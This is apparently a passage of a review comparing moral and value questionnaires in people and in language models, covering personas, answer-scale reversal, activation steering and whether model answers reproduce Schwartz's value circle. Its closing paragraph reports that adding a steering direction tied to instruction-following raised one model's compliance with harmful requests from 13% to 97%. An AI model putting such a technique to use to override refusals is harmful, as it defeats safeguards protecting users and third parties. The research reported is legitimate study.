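| Security | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Conformity | −0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Tradition | −0.20 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Benevolence | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Universalism | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.29 |

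Community correlates equally with benevolence and power, which Schwartz places in opposing groups. The researchers explain that community includes both care for one's group and respect for its hierarchy. Benevolence and power also border conservation on either side, and community correlates positively with every value between them, which makes the result less surprising. Autonomy leans towards openness to change, while community and divinity lean towards conservation. Much of the difference between the three ethics therefore lies along Schwartz's opposition between openness to change and conservation, at least in this small sample.

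The highest correlation, between divinity and tradition, comes partly from overlapping content, since both scales include questions about religion. The MFQ-1's purity scales overlap with the SVS in the same way. In Curry and colleagues' American sample, they correlated at 0.59 (relevance) and 0.52 (judgment) with the SVS item "devout". Most correlations in that sample were positive, even where the theories suggest a conflict. For instance, people who valued power scored higher on the MFQ-1's fairness judgments (0.32). Some respondents probably rated everything highly, which inflates the correlations between any two questionnaires.

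### Schwartz and other models of values

Psychologists have also compared Schwartz's theory with other models of general values. For *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, 271 psychology students at Cardiff University completed questionnaires based on seven models. The analysis excluded four of the models, three because their scales were too unreliable and one, Milton Rokeach's survey of 36 values, because its items overlapped too much statistically.

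The three remaining models were Schwartz's refined set of 19 values, the Brazilian psychologist Valdiney Gouveia's functional theory of six value types, and social value orientation, which classifies people by how they divide points between themselves and a stranger. The table shows how much of the variation in students' self-reported behaviour and mental health each model explained, adjusted for its number of categories.

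| Model | Prosocial behaviour | Mental health | Environmental behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz, 19 values | 14% | 16% | 23% |
| Gouveia, 6 types | 6% | 3% (not significant) | 8% |
| Social value orientation | Under 1% | Under 1% | 2% |

Schwartz's model predicted all three best, but this doesn't make its categories more universal. Environmental behaviour correlated most strongly (0.48) with the nature part of universalism, whose items are about caring for nature. Neither of the other two models has a category for that.

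Schwartz's and Gouveia's categories match only partly. Gouveia's normative values correlated at 0.71 with Schwartz's tradition, and his promotion values (power, prestige and success) at 0.59 with the dominance part of power. His interactive values, such as affection and belonging, had no single counterpart and correlated about equally with achievement (0.44), caring (0.42) and personal security (0.41). Schwartz started from Rokeach's list, and the two models draw on some of the same earlier theories of values. Schwartz has also argued that Gouveia's model isn't distinct from his own.

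When the researchers put both sets of values on one map, the fit was poor (stress 0.25). Adding a third dimension reduced the stress to 0.16, but that dimension seemed to separate the two questionnaires rather than different kinds of value. With four dimensions, only Schwartz's four higher-order values were still recognisable. The study didn't include any of the three moral taxonomies. Of the 236 students in the main analysis, 212 were women.

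### Whether care and purity are separate domains

Under MAC, something is a separate moral domain only if it solves a distinct problem of cooperation. By this test, moral foundations theory omits family, reciprocity, bravery and property, and should drop care and purity. Curry and colleagues treat care, like harm, as part of every kind of cooperation rather than a separate category. They object to purity because disgusting behaviours, such as incest and poor personal hygiene, can affect other people in many unrelated ways.

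In *Moral Foundations Theory*, Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) accept that the theory's original list of foundations was somewhat arbitrary, and they invite researchers to propose new foundations or show that existing ones should be merged or dropped. Because the list is open to revision and isn't derived from a theory of cooperation, it can include a concern that people moralise even if nobody can say what problem it solves, but this also makes the list hard to refute.

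Two other theories, like MAC, do not treat purity as a separate domain, but they differ from MAC on much of the rest. Relational models theory, developed by the anthropologist Alan Fiske, shares MAC's view that harm and purity are not separate domains, but unlike MAC it doesn't distinguish family from group or reciprocity from fairness. In the theory of dyadic morality, impure acts are a kind of harm, and the purpose of all moral rules is to prevent harm.

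Curry and colleagues tried to settle the matter with factor analysis, which finds groups of items that people answer in similar ways. In samples of 1,392 Britons and 469 Americans, the Relevance section of the MAC questionnaire produced the seven predicted factors. The Judgment section also did so in Britain, but in America the usual test suggested only five. The MFQ-1 didn't produce its five foundations in either country. Among 1,042 Britons, its relevance items formed one group for care and fairness and another for loyalty and authority, with one item about disgust left over.

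This counts clearly against the MFQ-1, but it is weaker evidence about morality itself. Curry and colleagues chose the three items for each scale partly because they correlated well with the other items written for it. The three bravery items in the Relevance section are whether someone "acted heroically", "showed courage in the face of adversity" and "was brave". Items that are nearly synonyms will form a factor whether or not bravery is a basic part of morality. Since the MAC questionnaire has no scales for care or purity, it can't show whether better items would have separated them.

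Two results favour moral foundations theory over MAC. Participants rated purity as relevant to right and wrong, which Curry and colleagues acknowledge appears to contradict MAC. They suggest that sympathy and disgust may be psychological mechanisms that help solve several problems of cooperation. The MFQ-2 also separates care and purity much better than the MFQ-1 did, so the two failed to form separate factors at least partly because of flaws in the older questionnaire.

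### A direct comparison in Turkey

Psychologists in Turkey gave the MFQ-2 and the Relevance section of the MAC questionnaire to the same people. They recruited 1,892 adults through a survey company, then excluded those with incomplete or very unusual answers, which left 1,099. They describe the sample as representative of Turkey in age and gender, though they had excluded 42% of those recruited.

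Both structures fit the data very well, with comparative fit indices of 0.990 for the six foundations and 0.997 for the seven morals. The model for the foundations allowed items to load on more than one factor, and five of the 36 items were tied more closely to another foundation than to their own.

Participants also played two economic games. In the dictator game, one player decides how much money to share with another, which measures generosity. In the public goods game, players choose how much to put into a common pool, which the researchers double and divide equally among them. The size of each player's contribution measures cooperation.

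| | MFQ-2 | MAC questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance explained across eight outcomes | 12% | 5% |
| Correlation of total score with contributions to the pool | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Correlation of total score with religiosity | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The eight outcomes were behaviour in the two games, religiosity, political ideology, two tests of reflective thinking, dislike of uncertainty, and the belief that one person's gain is another's loss. The MFQ-2 explained more on average, but MAC better predicted generosity and cooperation. Each questionnaire did best on the kind of outcome central to its theory.

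MAC's advantage is modest. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for less than 5% of the variation in contributions, and the incentive was weak, because only two randomly chosen participants and their partners received money based on a game's outcome. Wording may have helped the MFQ-2 predict some of the other outcomes. On both the MFQ-2 and the scale for dislike of uncertainty, people rate how well statements describe them, so a habit of endorsing statements would raise both scores. In the MAC section, they rate how relevant various considerations are. The researchers call for a MAC questionnaire in the same format as the MFQ-2.

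### A few broad contrasts

The Turkish data also suggest that finer moral categories can add little. The six foundations were so closely related that one factor accounted for 73% of the variance in their scores. When the researchers grouped participants by their answers, one group scored high on everything and another scored low. The division between individualizing and binding foundations hardly appeared.

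One reason may be that moral questionnaires cover only part of Schwartz's circle. Care, loyalty, authority and fairness all belong to its social side, which combines self-transcendence and conservation. A contrast between self and others can't appear clearly in a questionnaire with no items about ambition or pleasure. That leaves the difference between self-transcendence and conservation, which is small where the circle is nearly flat, as it was in the European Social Survey's Turkish samples. Care and authority should therefore be hard to separate in Turkey.

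If this is right, the individualizing and binding foundations should separate most clearly in countries with round circles. Atari and colleagues' networks only partly support this. The two groups separated in Ireland and New Zealand, but not in Belgium or Switzerland. Uniform answering could also make all the foundations correlate in Turkey.

Two broad contrasts, self against others and openness against conservation, explain much of the agreement between Schwartz's values and the moral foundations, but they miss some of what the separate moral categories measure. In Curry and colleagues' American sample, the Judgment section of the MAC questionnaire explained 44% of the variation in a separate measure of family values, while the Judgment section of the MFQ-1, which has no family scale, explained 29%. The MFQ-1's relevance items explained 37% of the variation in the importance of being devout,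 while MAC's explained 17%. A profile based on either list alone would miss some of what the other measures.

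## Moral foundations questionnaires given to language models

Researchers have given both versions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to language models and compared the scores with people's. Many models produce a full profile, and some give almost identical answers every time. But a model's profile can change when researchers reverse the answer scale, switch languages or ask the model to play a character. In the most direct test so far, models' profiles also didn't match the advice they gave on everyday dilemmas. These studies don't establish that the items group into foundations when models answer them, so the evidence supporting the questionnaires in people doesn't apply to models.

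### How a model takes the questionnaire

Most researchers send each item as a separate request, so earlier answers can't affect later ones. The prompt contains the instructions, the item, the answer scale and a request to reply with a number. A program extracts the number, and the researchers average or add up the answers for each foundation, as they would for a person.

A model picks its words at random, weighted by probability, so it can answer the same question differently each time. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. Some researchers repeat each question and average the replies. Others read the probability of each digit directly, which not every provider allows. If a model gives the answer 4 a probability of 50%, 5 a probability of 30% and 6 a probability of 20%, its score for the item is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.7.

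Researchers can change the questionnaire's language or add a persona (a short description of someone for the model to imitate), then compare the model's answers with human averages. By 2024, Abdulhai and colleagues had compared GPT-3 and PaLM with American samples on the MFQ-1, but both models are long out of date.

### Playing people from 19 countries

Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, asked six open-weight models, a small and a large version each of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, to answer the MFQ-2 as people from the 19 countries in Atari and colleagues' second study. Each model answered 50 times per country. Münker concludes that the models understate moral differences between countries and represent Western views better than others.

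Münker's description of the method wrongly lists liberty/oppression and a single fairness dimension among the MFQ-2's dimensions. The MFQ-2 measures equality and proportionality instead. The appendix reprints the correct 36 items and includes those two foundations in the scoring, and one of the results tables reports scores for both. (The appendix also labels the authority items "care", apparently by mistake.) The error therefore seems to affect the description rather than the data, but none of the scores measures how much a model values freedom from domination. A low equality score also isn't evidence that a model opposes equal rights, because the equality items are about money, resources and rewards.

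A more serious problem is that some of the average absolute differences Münker reports between human and model answers are impossible on a five-point scale. Egyptians averaged 4.18 across the six foundations, so a model that answered 1 to every item would differ from them by only 3.18 points on average. The reported difference for the small Mistral model is 4.79. The figures may instead be sums or some other kind of distance.

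The average distance from the models is 1.42 for the five African countries and 1.57 for the five European ones, so even as a rough ranking, the distances don't show that the models represent Western views better. Japan was the furthest from the models, at 2.97. But Japanese respondents gave unusually low ratings on almost every foundation, so a model that rates most statements highly will be far from them whatever its priorities. The small Mistral model was closest to Japan and furthest from Egypt, where respondents gave very high ratings. This is what one would expect if the model gave low ratings to everything. The distances may therefore depend more on how high the ratings are overall than on which foundations are rated highest.

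Münker also reports that answers given for different countries were often statistically indistinguishable, but a count of the published results suggests otherwise. In five of the six models, the country had a significant effect on most of the 36 items, from 21 in each Llama model to 34 in the small Qwen model. In the small Mistral model, the effect was significant on only two. However, with up to 950 answers per item, a test can detect very small effects, so the models could react to nationality and still understate how much countries differ.

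### Playing other characters

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had models role-play from 100 character descriptions instead of nationalities. Fifteen models answered the MFQ-1's 30 items ten times in each role, for a total of 30,000 requests per model. The temperature was low, so answers varied little by chance.

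The researchers define a model's moral robustness as

*R* = 1/σ̄

where σ̄ is the average standard deviation of its ten answers to the same question in the same role. Robustness ranged from about 3.3 in DeepSeek V3 and two Grok models to 108 in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The developer's model family explained 96% of the variation in the logarithm of robustness.

This 33-fold range comes from taking the reciprocals of small numbers, so it corresponds to a small difference in points. On the questionnaire's scale from 0 to 5, the typical variation was 0.009 points in the most stable model and about 0.3 in the least stable ones. Changing the role had a larger effect in every model. Costa and colleagues measured this effect as the standard deviation of a model's average answers across the 100 roles, which ranged from 0.66 to 1.04 points.

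They attribute robustness mainly to post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour. The similarity within families fits this explanation, but they didn't compare the same models before and after post-training. Robustness also isn't evidence that the answers are meaningful, since a model that answered 3 to every question would be perfectly robust.

In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) built far more characters, 93,312 in all, by combining every level of ten cultural variables, including religiosity, national pride and trust in other people. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20B wrote a profile for each one, and the researchers had a model answer all 36 MFQ-2 items as that character. They repeated the analysis with two other models.

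Loyalty, authority and purity scores varied clearly with the cultural variables, while care, equality and proportionality scores varied much less. Greco and colleagues suggest that this is because the first three, known as the binding foundations, are more closely tied to group norms and tradition. The choice of variables probably also contributed. In all three models, loyalty scores varied with national pride, and three of the six loyalty items are about one's country. A model playing someone "very proud" of their nation would naturally agree with those items. Most of the equality items are about income differences, but none of the ten variables is directly about them.

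People's care and equality scores vary between countries. In Atari and colleagues' data, Egyptians scored more than a point higher than Japanese respondents on both. Greco and colleagues compared the models' MFQ-2 scores with another model's estimate of how each cultural trait relates to each foundation, not with human scores. Their results therefore describe models' associations between culture and morality, which may include stereotypes.

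### Changing the language

As a side analysis in *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave the MFQ-1 to 13 open-weight models in six languages and averaged the answers over several versions of the prompt. Care scored fairly high in most languages, while purity was distinctively high in Hindi and loyalty was low in English and Russian. These findings are provisional. The researchers say that the results come from an earlier set of languages and that they still have to redo the Arabic and Russian analyses. They also warn that the answers may not reflect stable values.

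Aksoy found similar variation across eight languages in 2025 using the MFQ-2, according to Andersen and Dichas, whose study appears below. Since the same model answers in every language, if its answers differ between languages, either the translations aren't equivalent or the model has no single profile.

Judgments of particular cases also change with the language. Farid and colleagues describe a person who stops exercising because their trainer is resting after overwork. The model accepted this as a valid excuse in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish but rejected it in Arabic.

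### Reversing the answer scale

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave the MFQ-1, a sexism test and a racism test to 17 models, with five runs each. The answers were acceptably consistent when the researchers reworded items slightly or changed the punctuation at the end of the prompt. Reversing the order of the answer options, which has little or no effect on people, made the answers much less consistent, especially in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

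Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, measured how much reversal can change a profile. They gave a Norwegian version of the MFQ-1 to six open-weight models and compared their answers with those of 1,282 Norwegians. Items are scored from 1 to 6, and each foundation's total ranges from 6 to 36. Two extra items check whether respondents are paying attention.

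Three models failed these checks, but their profiles were still close to the Norwegian average because their answers were flat or clustered around the middle of the scale. One of them nearly always chose 1 until the researchers ended the prompt with the Norwegian word for "Answer". A fourth model, Qwen3-8B, passed the checks with a probability of 99% on the usual scale but only 30% on the reversed one. It seems to have responded more to the position of the numbers than to their meaning.

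To measure how far a model is from the average Norwegian, Andersen and Dichas used the squared Mahalanobis distance,

*d*² = (**x** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**)

where **x** contains the model's five scores, **μ** the Norwegian averages and Σ the covariances among the Norwegians' scores. A gap counts for less if Norwegians themselves vary a lot in that direction. The Norwegians' own average *d*² is about 5, because with five foundations the formula always gives that result for the sample that supplied **μ** and Σ.

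| Model | Usual scale | Reversed scale | Average profile of both | Average profile with Norwegian persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 5.42 | 2.80 | 3.65 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.98 | 4.42 | 6.26 | 2.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.59 | Failed checks | Not available | 1.81 |

Reversing the scale roughly halved the distance for both models that passed the checks in both directions. The persona reduced it further and let Qwen3-8B pass the checks on the reversed scale. Andersen and Dichas find this striking because the persona contained no information about how Norwegians had answered. But it described someone with a "moderate" moral outlook typical of Norway, which may have encouraged answers nearer the middle. The resulting profiles are also closer to the Norwegian average than most Norwegians are. If Norwegians' scores follow a normal distribution, only about 16% have a *d*² below 2.05.

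In a second experiment, they changed the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They took the difference between the activations for a sentence about loyalty and one about betrayal, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations while the model answered. The table shows Gemma 4's scores on the usual scale.

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | *d*² |
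|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 5.42 |
| Towards loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 | 5.67 |
| Towards betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 1.87 |
| Norwegian average | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 0 |

Steering towards loyalty raised authority and purity even more than loyalty. Steering towards betrayal didn't lower loyalty at all, but it brought the profile much closer to the Norwegian average, mainly by lowering care and fairness. A small distance is therefore poor evidence that a model shares Norwegians' morals. The failure to steer loyalty separately says less about the model, since the researchers tried only one pair of sentences and one layer. (Other researchers can detect the foundations in models' activations, according to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026).)

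### Questionnaire answers and particular cases

Jung and colleagues also asked the 17 models for advice on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor performance to a manager. They used GPT-4o to classify whether the advice upheld a given foundation. If the questionnaire scores predicted advice, a model with a high authority score would advise people against opposing authority more often than a model with a low score. The researchers found no correspondence between questionnaire scores and advice.

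This result counts against using the scores to predict behaviour, but the study could easily have missed a modest relationship, because with 17 models a correlation must be about 0.48 to reach statistical significance. People's scores don't always predict their behaviour well either, as the public goods game in Turkey showed.

Researchers can ask models to rate specific acts instead of abstract statements. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a separate instrument with 116 short scenarios, such as a student copying a classmate's answers in an exam. Unlike the MFQ-2, the vignettes cover liberty. The models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than a representative sample of Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity as less serious. Larger and more capable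 models tended to be further from the American average.

The Norwegian questionnaire results only partly agree. Gemma 4 scored well above Norwegians on care and fairness but close to them on the binding foundations. Qwen3-14B also scored far above Norwegians on purity (26.7 against 20.0). The two studies used different models, instruments and human populations, any of which could explain the discrepancy.

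A direct comparison requires giving both instruments to the same models, as Nunes and colleagues did in 2024 with GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Later researchers describe the results differently. According to Kirgis, the results showed significant inconsistencies between the two instruments, while Jung and colleagues describe the validity as reasonable and the reliability as low.

### Whether the items form foundations

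People who agree strongly with one care item tend to agree with the others, which partly justifies combining the items into a care score. Testing whether the same is true of language models requires a sample of respondents that differ from one another, and it isn't obvious what that sample should be.

Repeated runs of one model don't work well as respondents if each item is a separate request. Chance variation in the answer to one care item is then unrelated to variation in the next, so the correlations between items will be close to zero. Andersen and Dichas had this problem and could not test whether the models reproduce the Norwegian pattern, in which care and fairness correlate at 0.61. Using personas as respondents creates variation, but the correlations then show how a model portrays different people. Using different models avoids both problems, but there are few of them, and many are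 closely related.

Kirgis correlated scores across models, using the vignettes rather than the questionnaire. Loyalty, authority and purity correlated with one another, as the theory predicts, but care correlated strongly with authority and purity and not with fairness. Kirgis suspects that developers' efforts to prevent toxic output make models judge violations of care, authority and purity severely. If so, the scores would reflect a developer's safety policy as well as the foundations they are named after.

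Results from other questionnaires are mixed. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), the factor structure of a questionnaire about learning did not fit the answers of any of five language models well (comparative fit indices of 0.71 to 0.83). Jung and colleagues cite two studies of personality tests in which the models' answers formed arbitrary factors unlike the human ones. By contrast, answers from respondents simulated by a language model in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) fitted the expected structure (0.954) and showed metric invariance between simulated men and women. That invariance test did not compare models with people.

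Questions written for models may work better than questions written for people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 240-item questionnaire whose factors stayed almost the same when the researchers averaged each model's 15 runs. But the paper also reports that the models' descriptions of themselves didn't match their behaviour, so consistent factors aren't enough to make a score useful for prediction.

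Comparing models with people requires measurement invariance as well. *Position* (2025), which calls for tests designed specifically for AI, argues that researchers can't treat a model's score as equivalent to a human one without testing this first. For example, if post-training led a model to express sympathy in almost any context, its answers to all the care items might be a point higher than those of a person with the same priorities. The MFQ-2's good results across 19 countries couldn't reveal this, because every respondent was human.

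### Comparing models under fixed conditions

Scores could still be useful for comparing models. If two models answer the same items with the same prompt and scale, a consistent difference in their scores reflects a real difference in their answers, whatever the items measure. For example, a developer could use the questionnaire to check whether an update had changed a model's answers about authority.

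The Norwegian study gives this defence some support. Gemma 4 was closer to the Norwegian average than Qwen3-14B in both scale directions. But Qwen3-14B was closer on the reversed scale (4.42) than Gemma 4 was on the usual one (5.42), so comparing results from studies with different formats could rank the models wrongly. For the three models that passed the checks on the usual scale, personas that emphasised individualizing or binding concerns also moved scores in the expected direction, so those models were responding to at least some of the items' content.

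Researchers can reduce the influence of any one format by using several. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) presents each pair of moral violations in both orders, and *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) cites advice to combine results from different prompt designs. People's moral judgments also shift with order and wording, so some sensitivity to them doesn't justify discarding a questionnaire. But averaging helps only if the model is responding to the content in each format. Andersen and Dichas averaged the two scale directions only for models that passed the checks in both, and they don't claim that the average is more accurate than either direction alone.

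Consistent answers also do not show that a model is responding to the content of the questions. Andersen and Dichas tried four endings for the prompt and found that two models that had failed the attention checks still ranked the five foundations in a similar order each time. Agreement among the four rankings was 0.96 for one model and 0.76 for the other, where 1 is perfect.

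## Whether language models reproduce the structure of human values

A model could rank values much as people do even if its values were related to one another quite differently. In human studies, the correlations between values come from differences between respondents. Researchers studying a model therefore have to decide what to vary between sets of answers, and the results so far depend heavily on that decision.

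### What takes the place of respondents

Researchers can treat repeated runs, role-played characters or different models as respondents, but the answers from any of these can vary too little. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. They converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values and did the same for about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. In 11 of 21 representative models, the scores varied less than those of any national group.

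Most of the models were also further from the closest country than any two countries were from each other. About 92% of the squared distance came from differences in average scores, so the models differed from the countries mainly in their priorities. The variances are not directly comparable, because a country's scores vary between people and a model's vary between scenarios and runs.

Low variance matters because it can hide a structure that is really there. Suppose two values each have a real variance of *s*² across respondents, and random error adds *e*² to each. Then

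observed correlation = true correlation × *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²)

If two values have a true correlation of 0.6, and each has a real variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.5, their observed correlation is 0.4. If the respondents are more alike, so that the real variance is only 0.1, and the error variance stays the same, the observed correlation falls to 0.1. A study that finds no circle in a model's answers may therefore have used respondents that were too alike.

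### Questionnaires answered in character

In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, an early test of structure, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave Schwartz's 57-item portrait questionnaire to six now-outdated models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. Each model answered 300 times for each of five kinds of prompt, at two temperature settings. All the items appeared in one conversation, so earlier answers could influence later ones.

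The researchers mapped the correlations between the 19 values and rotated each map to match the human one from Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 groups. The misfit is the sum of the squared distances between corresponding points, so 0 would be a perfect match. The averages in the table are across models and temperatures.

| What the prompt adds to the questionnaire | Average misfit | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
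| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| A title and surname | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| A short character sketch written by the model | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| One value to hold, such as "obeying all rules and laws" | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

With the plain questionnaire, the answers either hardly varied or were inconsistent across items about the same value. Rozen and colleagues conclude that a model can't be treated as an individual with a coherent set of priorities. The average ranking of values depended much less on the prompt. It correlated above 0.8 with the human ranking for many combinations of model and prompt, though GPT-4 with the plain questionnaire was a clear exception. A model can therefore rank values much as people do even when the correlations among its answers differ greatly from those in human data.

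Prompts that named a value worked best, and Rozen and colleagues show why. The model gave its highest score to the named value, slightly lower scores to that value's neighbours on the circle, and its lowest scores to values on the opposite side. In five of the six models, the scores followed a wave. If a model told to hold the value at position φ gives the value at position θ a centred score of

*a* cos(θ − φ)

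and the prompts cover the circle evenly, the covariance between the values at θ₁ and θ₂ is (*a*²/2) cos(θ₁ − θ₂). Each value has a variance of *a*²/2, so their correlation is cos(θ₁ − θ₂), which is a perfect circle.

The wave came from the model, since the prompt mentioned only one value and the model had to infer the other 18. But the roundness of the map is not evidence about the model, because it resulted from the researchers spreading their prompts evenly across the values. If they had taken 80% of their prompts from the two ends of Social versus Person Focus and 20% from the two ends of Growth versus Self-Protection, the same model would have varied four times as much on the first axis as on the second.

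Prompts that name no value are a fairer test, but their results were inconsistent. Prompts that gave only a title and surname produced a close match in Gemma 2 9B at the higher temperature (0.12) but a poor one in Gemini Pro at the lower temperature (0.71).

*Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) is a follow-up by one of the original researchers and two new co-authors. It tested seven open-weight models, including Qwen3 and gpt-oss, by prompting them with Schwartz's own descriptions of the ten values. The description of power reads, "You value social status and prestige, and control or dominance over people and resources." All seven models produced circular maps on the 40-item questionnaire. Similarity to the human map ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match, and larger models did not consistently do better.

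The mix of prompts again affected the result. According to earlier research, up to 53% of people have no single dominant value. When Yehudai and colleagues used answers given without a value prompt to represent these people, the average similarity rose from 0.79 to 0.83, and it rose for every model.

The prompts and the questionnaire share much of their content, so some agreement is expected. Yehudai and colleagues therefore also asked the models about donations to charity, helpfulness, personality and everyday behaviour. The correlations between values and these answers resembled the human pattern, with an average correlation of 0.59 between the two patterns. This average fell to 0.42 when the models saw a completed values questionnaire instead of a description, which suggests that the explicit value words in the descriptions produced part of the resemblance. The study measured behaviour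 only through answers to questions and choices in a hypothetical game.

### Different models as respondents

*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) describes five value factors built from models' own output and reports how they correlate with Schwartz's values across models.

| Schwartz value | Risk-taking | Rule-following | Social responsibility | Self-competence |
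|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Stimulation | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Achievement | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Power | 0.16 | −0.20 | −0.35 | 0.10 |
| Security | −0.78 | 0.62 | 0.32 | −0.06 |
| Conformity | −0.72 | 0.42 | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Benevolence | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.11 |

The contrast between openness to change and conservation is clear in the first two columns. The other contrast is weaker. Social responsibility correlates positively with benevolence and negatively with power, as the theory would suggest, but self-competence correlates strongly with achievement and hardly at all with power, achievement's neighbour on the circle. The fifth factor, rationality, had no correlation as high as 0.5 with any Schwartz value. The differences between models may also reflect how they answer questionnaires. The review *Large Language Model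 Psychometrics* (2025) warns that response habits and a bias towards socially desirable answers distort models' self-descriptions.

*Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that they are not. The researchers had two small models, Gemma-2B and Llama 3 8B, answer questions about 17 values while playing 100 roles, and also strengthened selected features of the models' activations. They then used an algorithm to infer from the answers which values influence which others. For comparison, they had GPT-4o draw up a graph of influences based on Schwartz's theory.

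The researchers tested both graphs on 25 new roles. When one value changed, the values expected to change with it under the models' own graph did so in 57% to 74% of cases. Under the rival graph, the expected changes occurred in only 43% to 51% of cases, and values expected to stay the same changed more often (50% to 60%).

This makes GPT-4o's graph a poor guide to the two models, but it is only weak evidence that their values are structured differently from people's. Schwartz's theory predicts correlations between values but little about which value causes another to change, and it doesn't cover some of the 17 values, such as social cynicism. Kang and colleagues also compared the models with an AI system's interpretation of a theory rather than with people's answers.

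### Sorting the same 140 statements

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people and 12 language models sort the same 140 English statements by moral priority. One statement was "Breaking a promise for personal advantage is a serious moral failure." Sorting makes respondents choose between statements, whereas a rating scale lets them call everything important. The people lived in 22 countries and had 17 native languages between them.

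People sorted the statements into nine columns, from −4 to +4, with a fixed number in each, including eight in the top column and 28 in the middle one. The models ranked all 140 statements, and a program divided the ranking into columns of the same sizes. Each model did this ten times at each of two temperatures, which gave 240 sorts.

Zheng and colleagues grouped people who had sorted the statements in similar ways and found three viewpoints, which they named empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. Each statement's place in the three viewpoints gave its three coordinates. For a model, the coordinates came from the three main patterns of difference between its ten runs. They then compared the human and model arrangements with two measures, both of which equal 1 for perfect agreement. The first correlates the coordinates after rotating one arrangement to match the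 other, and the second correlates the distances between every pair of statements.

| Model, at temperature 0 | Agreement between its own runs | Match of coordinates | Match of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | Undefined | Undefined |

Even GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which had the highest matches on the two measures, did not come close to the human arrangement. But the human coordinates describe how people with different outlooks disagree, while a model's coordinates describe how its answers to one prompt vary. Nobody would expect one person's slips in repeated sorts to reproduce the disagreements among 35 people. Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs were almost identical, so its coordinates depended on tiny differences. Qwen3-32B's runs were completely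 identical, which left nothing to analyse.

A fairer use of the same method would treat the 12 models as 12 participants and look for viewpoints among them. It might still fail, because the rankings were sensitive to the prompt's wording. When Zheng and colleagues reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average ranking correlated with the original at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at the higher temperature.

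The statements couldn't reveal Schwartz's full circle in any case. When Zheng and colleagues assigned each statement to one of his 19 values, 42 of the 140 went to the concern part of universalism, only one to hedonism, and none to stimulation, humility or power over resources.

### Directions inside the model

Researchers can also look for the circle in a model's activations, which removes the need for respondents. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) took 26,334 messages that people had sent to chatbots and generated replies with and without an instruction to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply expressed the value. The researchers then subtracted the average activations of the replies that didn't express the value from those of the replies that did, which gave a direction for that value.

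Every value therefore had two directions, a prompted one from replies written under the instruction and an intrinsic one from replies written without it. The researchers split each pair into a component the two directions share and a component that separates them. In Qwen2.5-7B, a plane captured 72.5% of the variance among the ten shared components. If the ten were all equally far apart, their variance would be spread evenly over nine dimensions, and a plane would capture only 22% of it.

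The four higher-order values lay roughly where Schwartz's theory puts them (*R*² of about 0.6 to 0.7), and the ten separate values matched the theory better than chance. The components that separate prompted from intrinsic expression pointed in similar directions for all ten values rather than following this layout, and they seem to concern obedience to instructions. Adding their average to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B raised its compliance with harmful requests from 13% to 97% on one test. Prompting a model to hold a value thus adds something that has little to do with values, so questionnaire studies that rely on such prompts call for caution.

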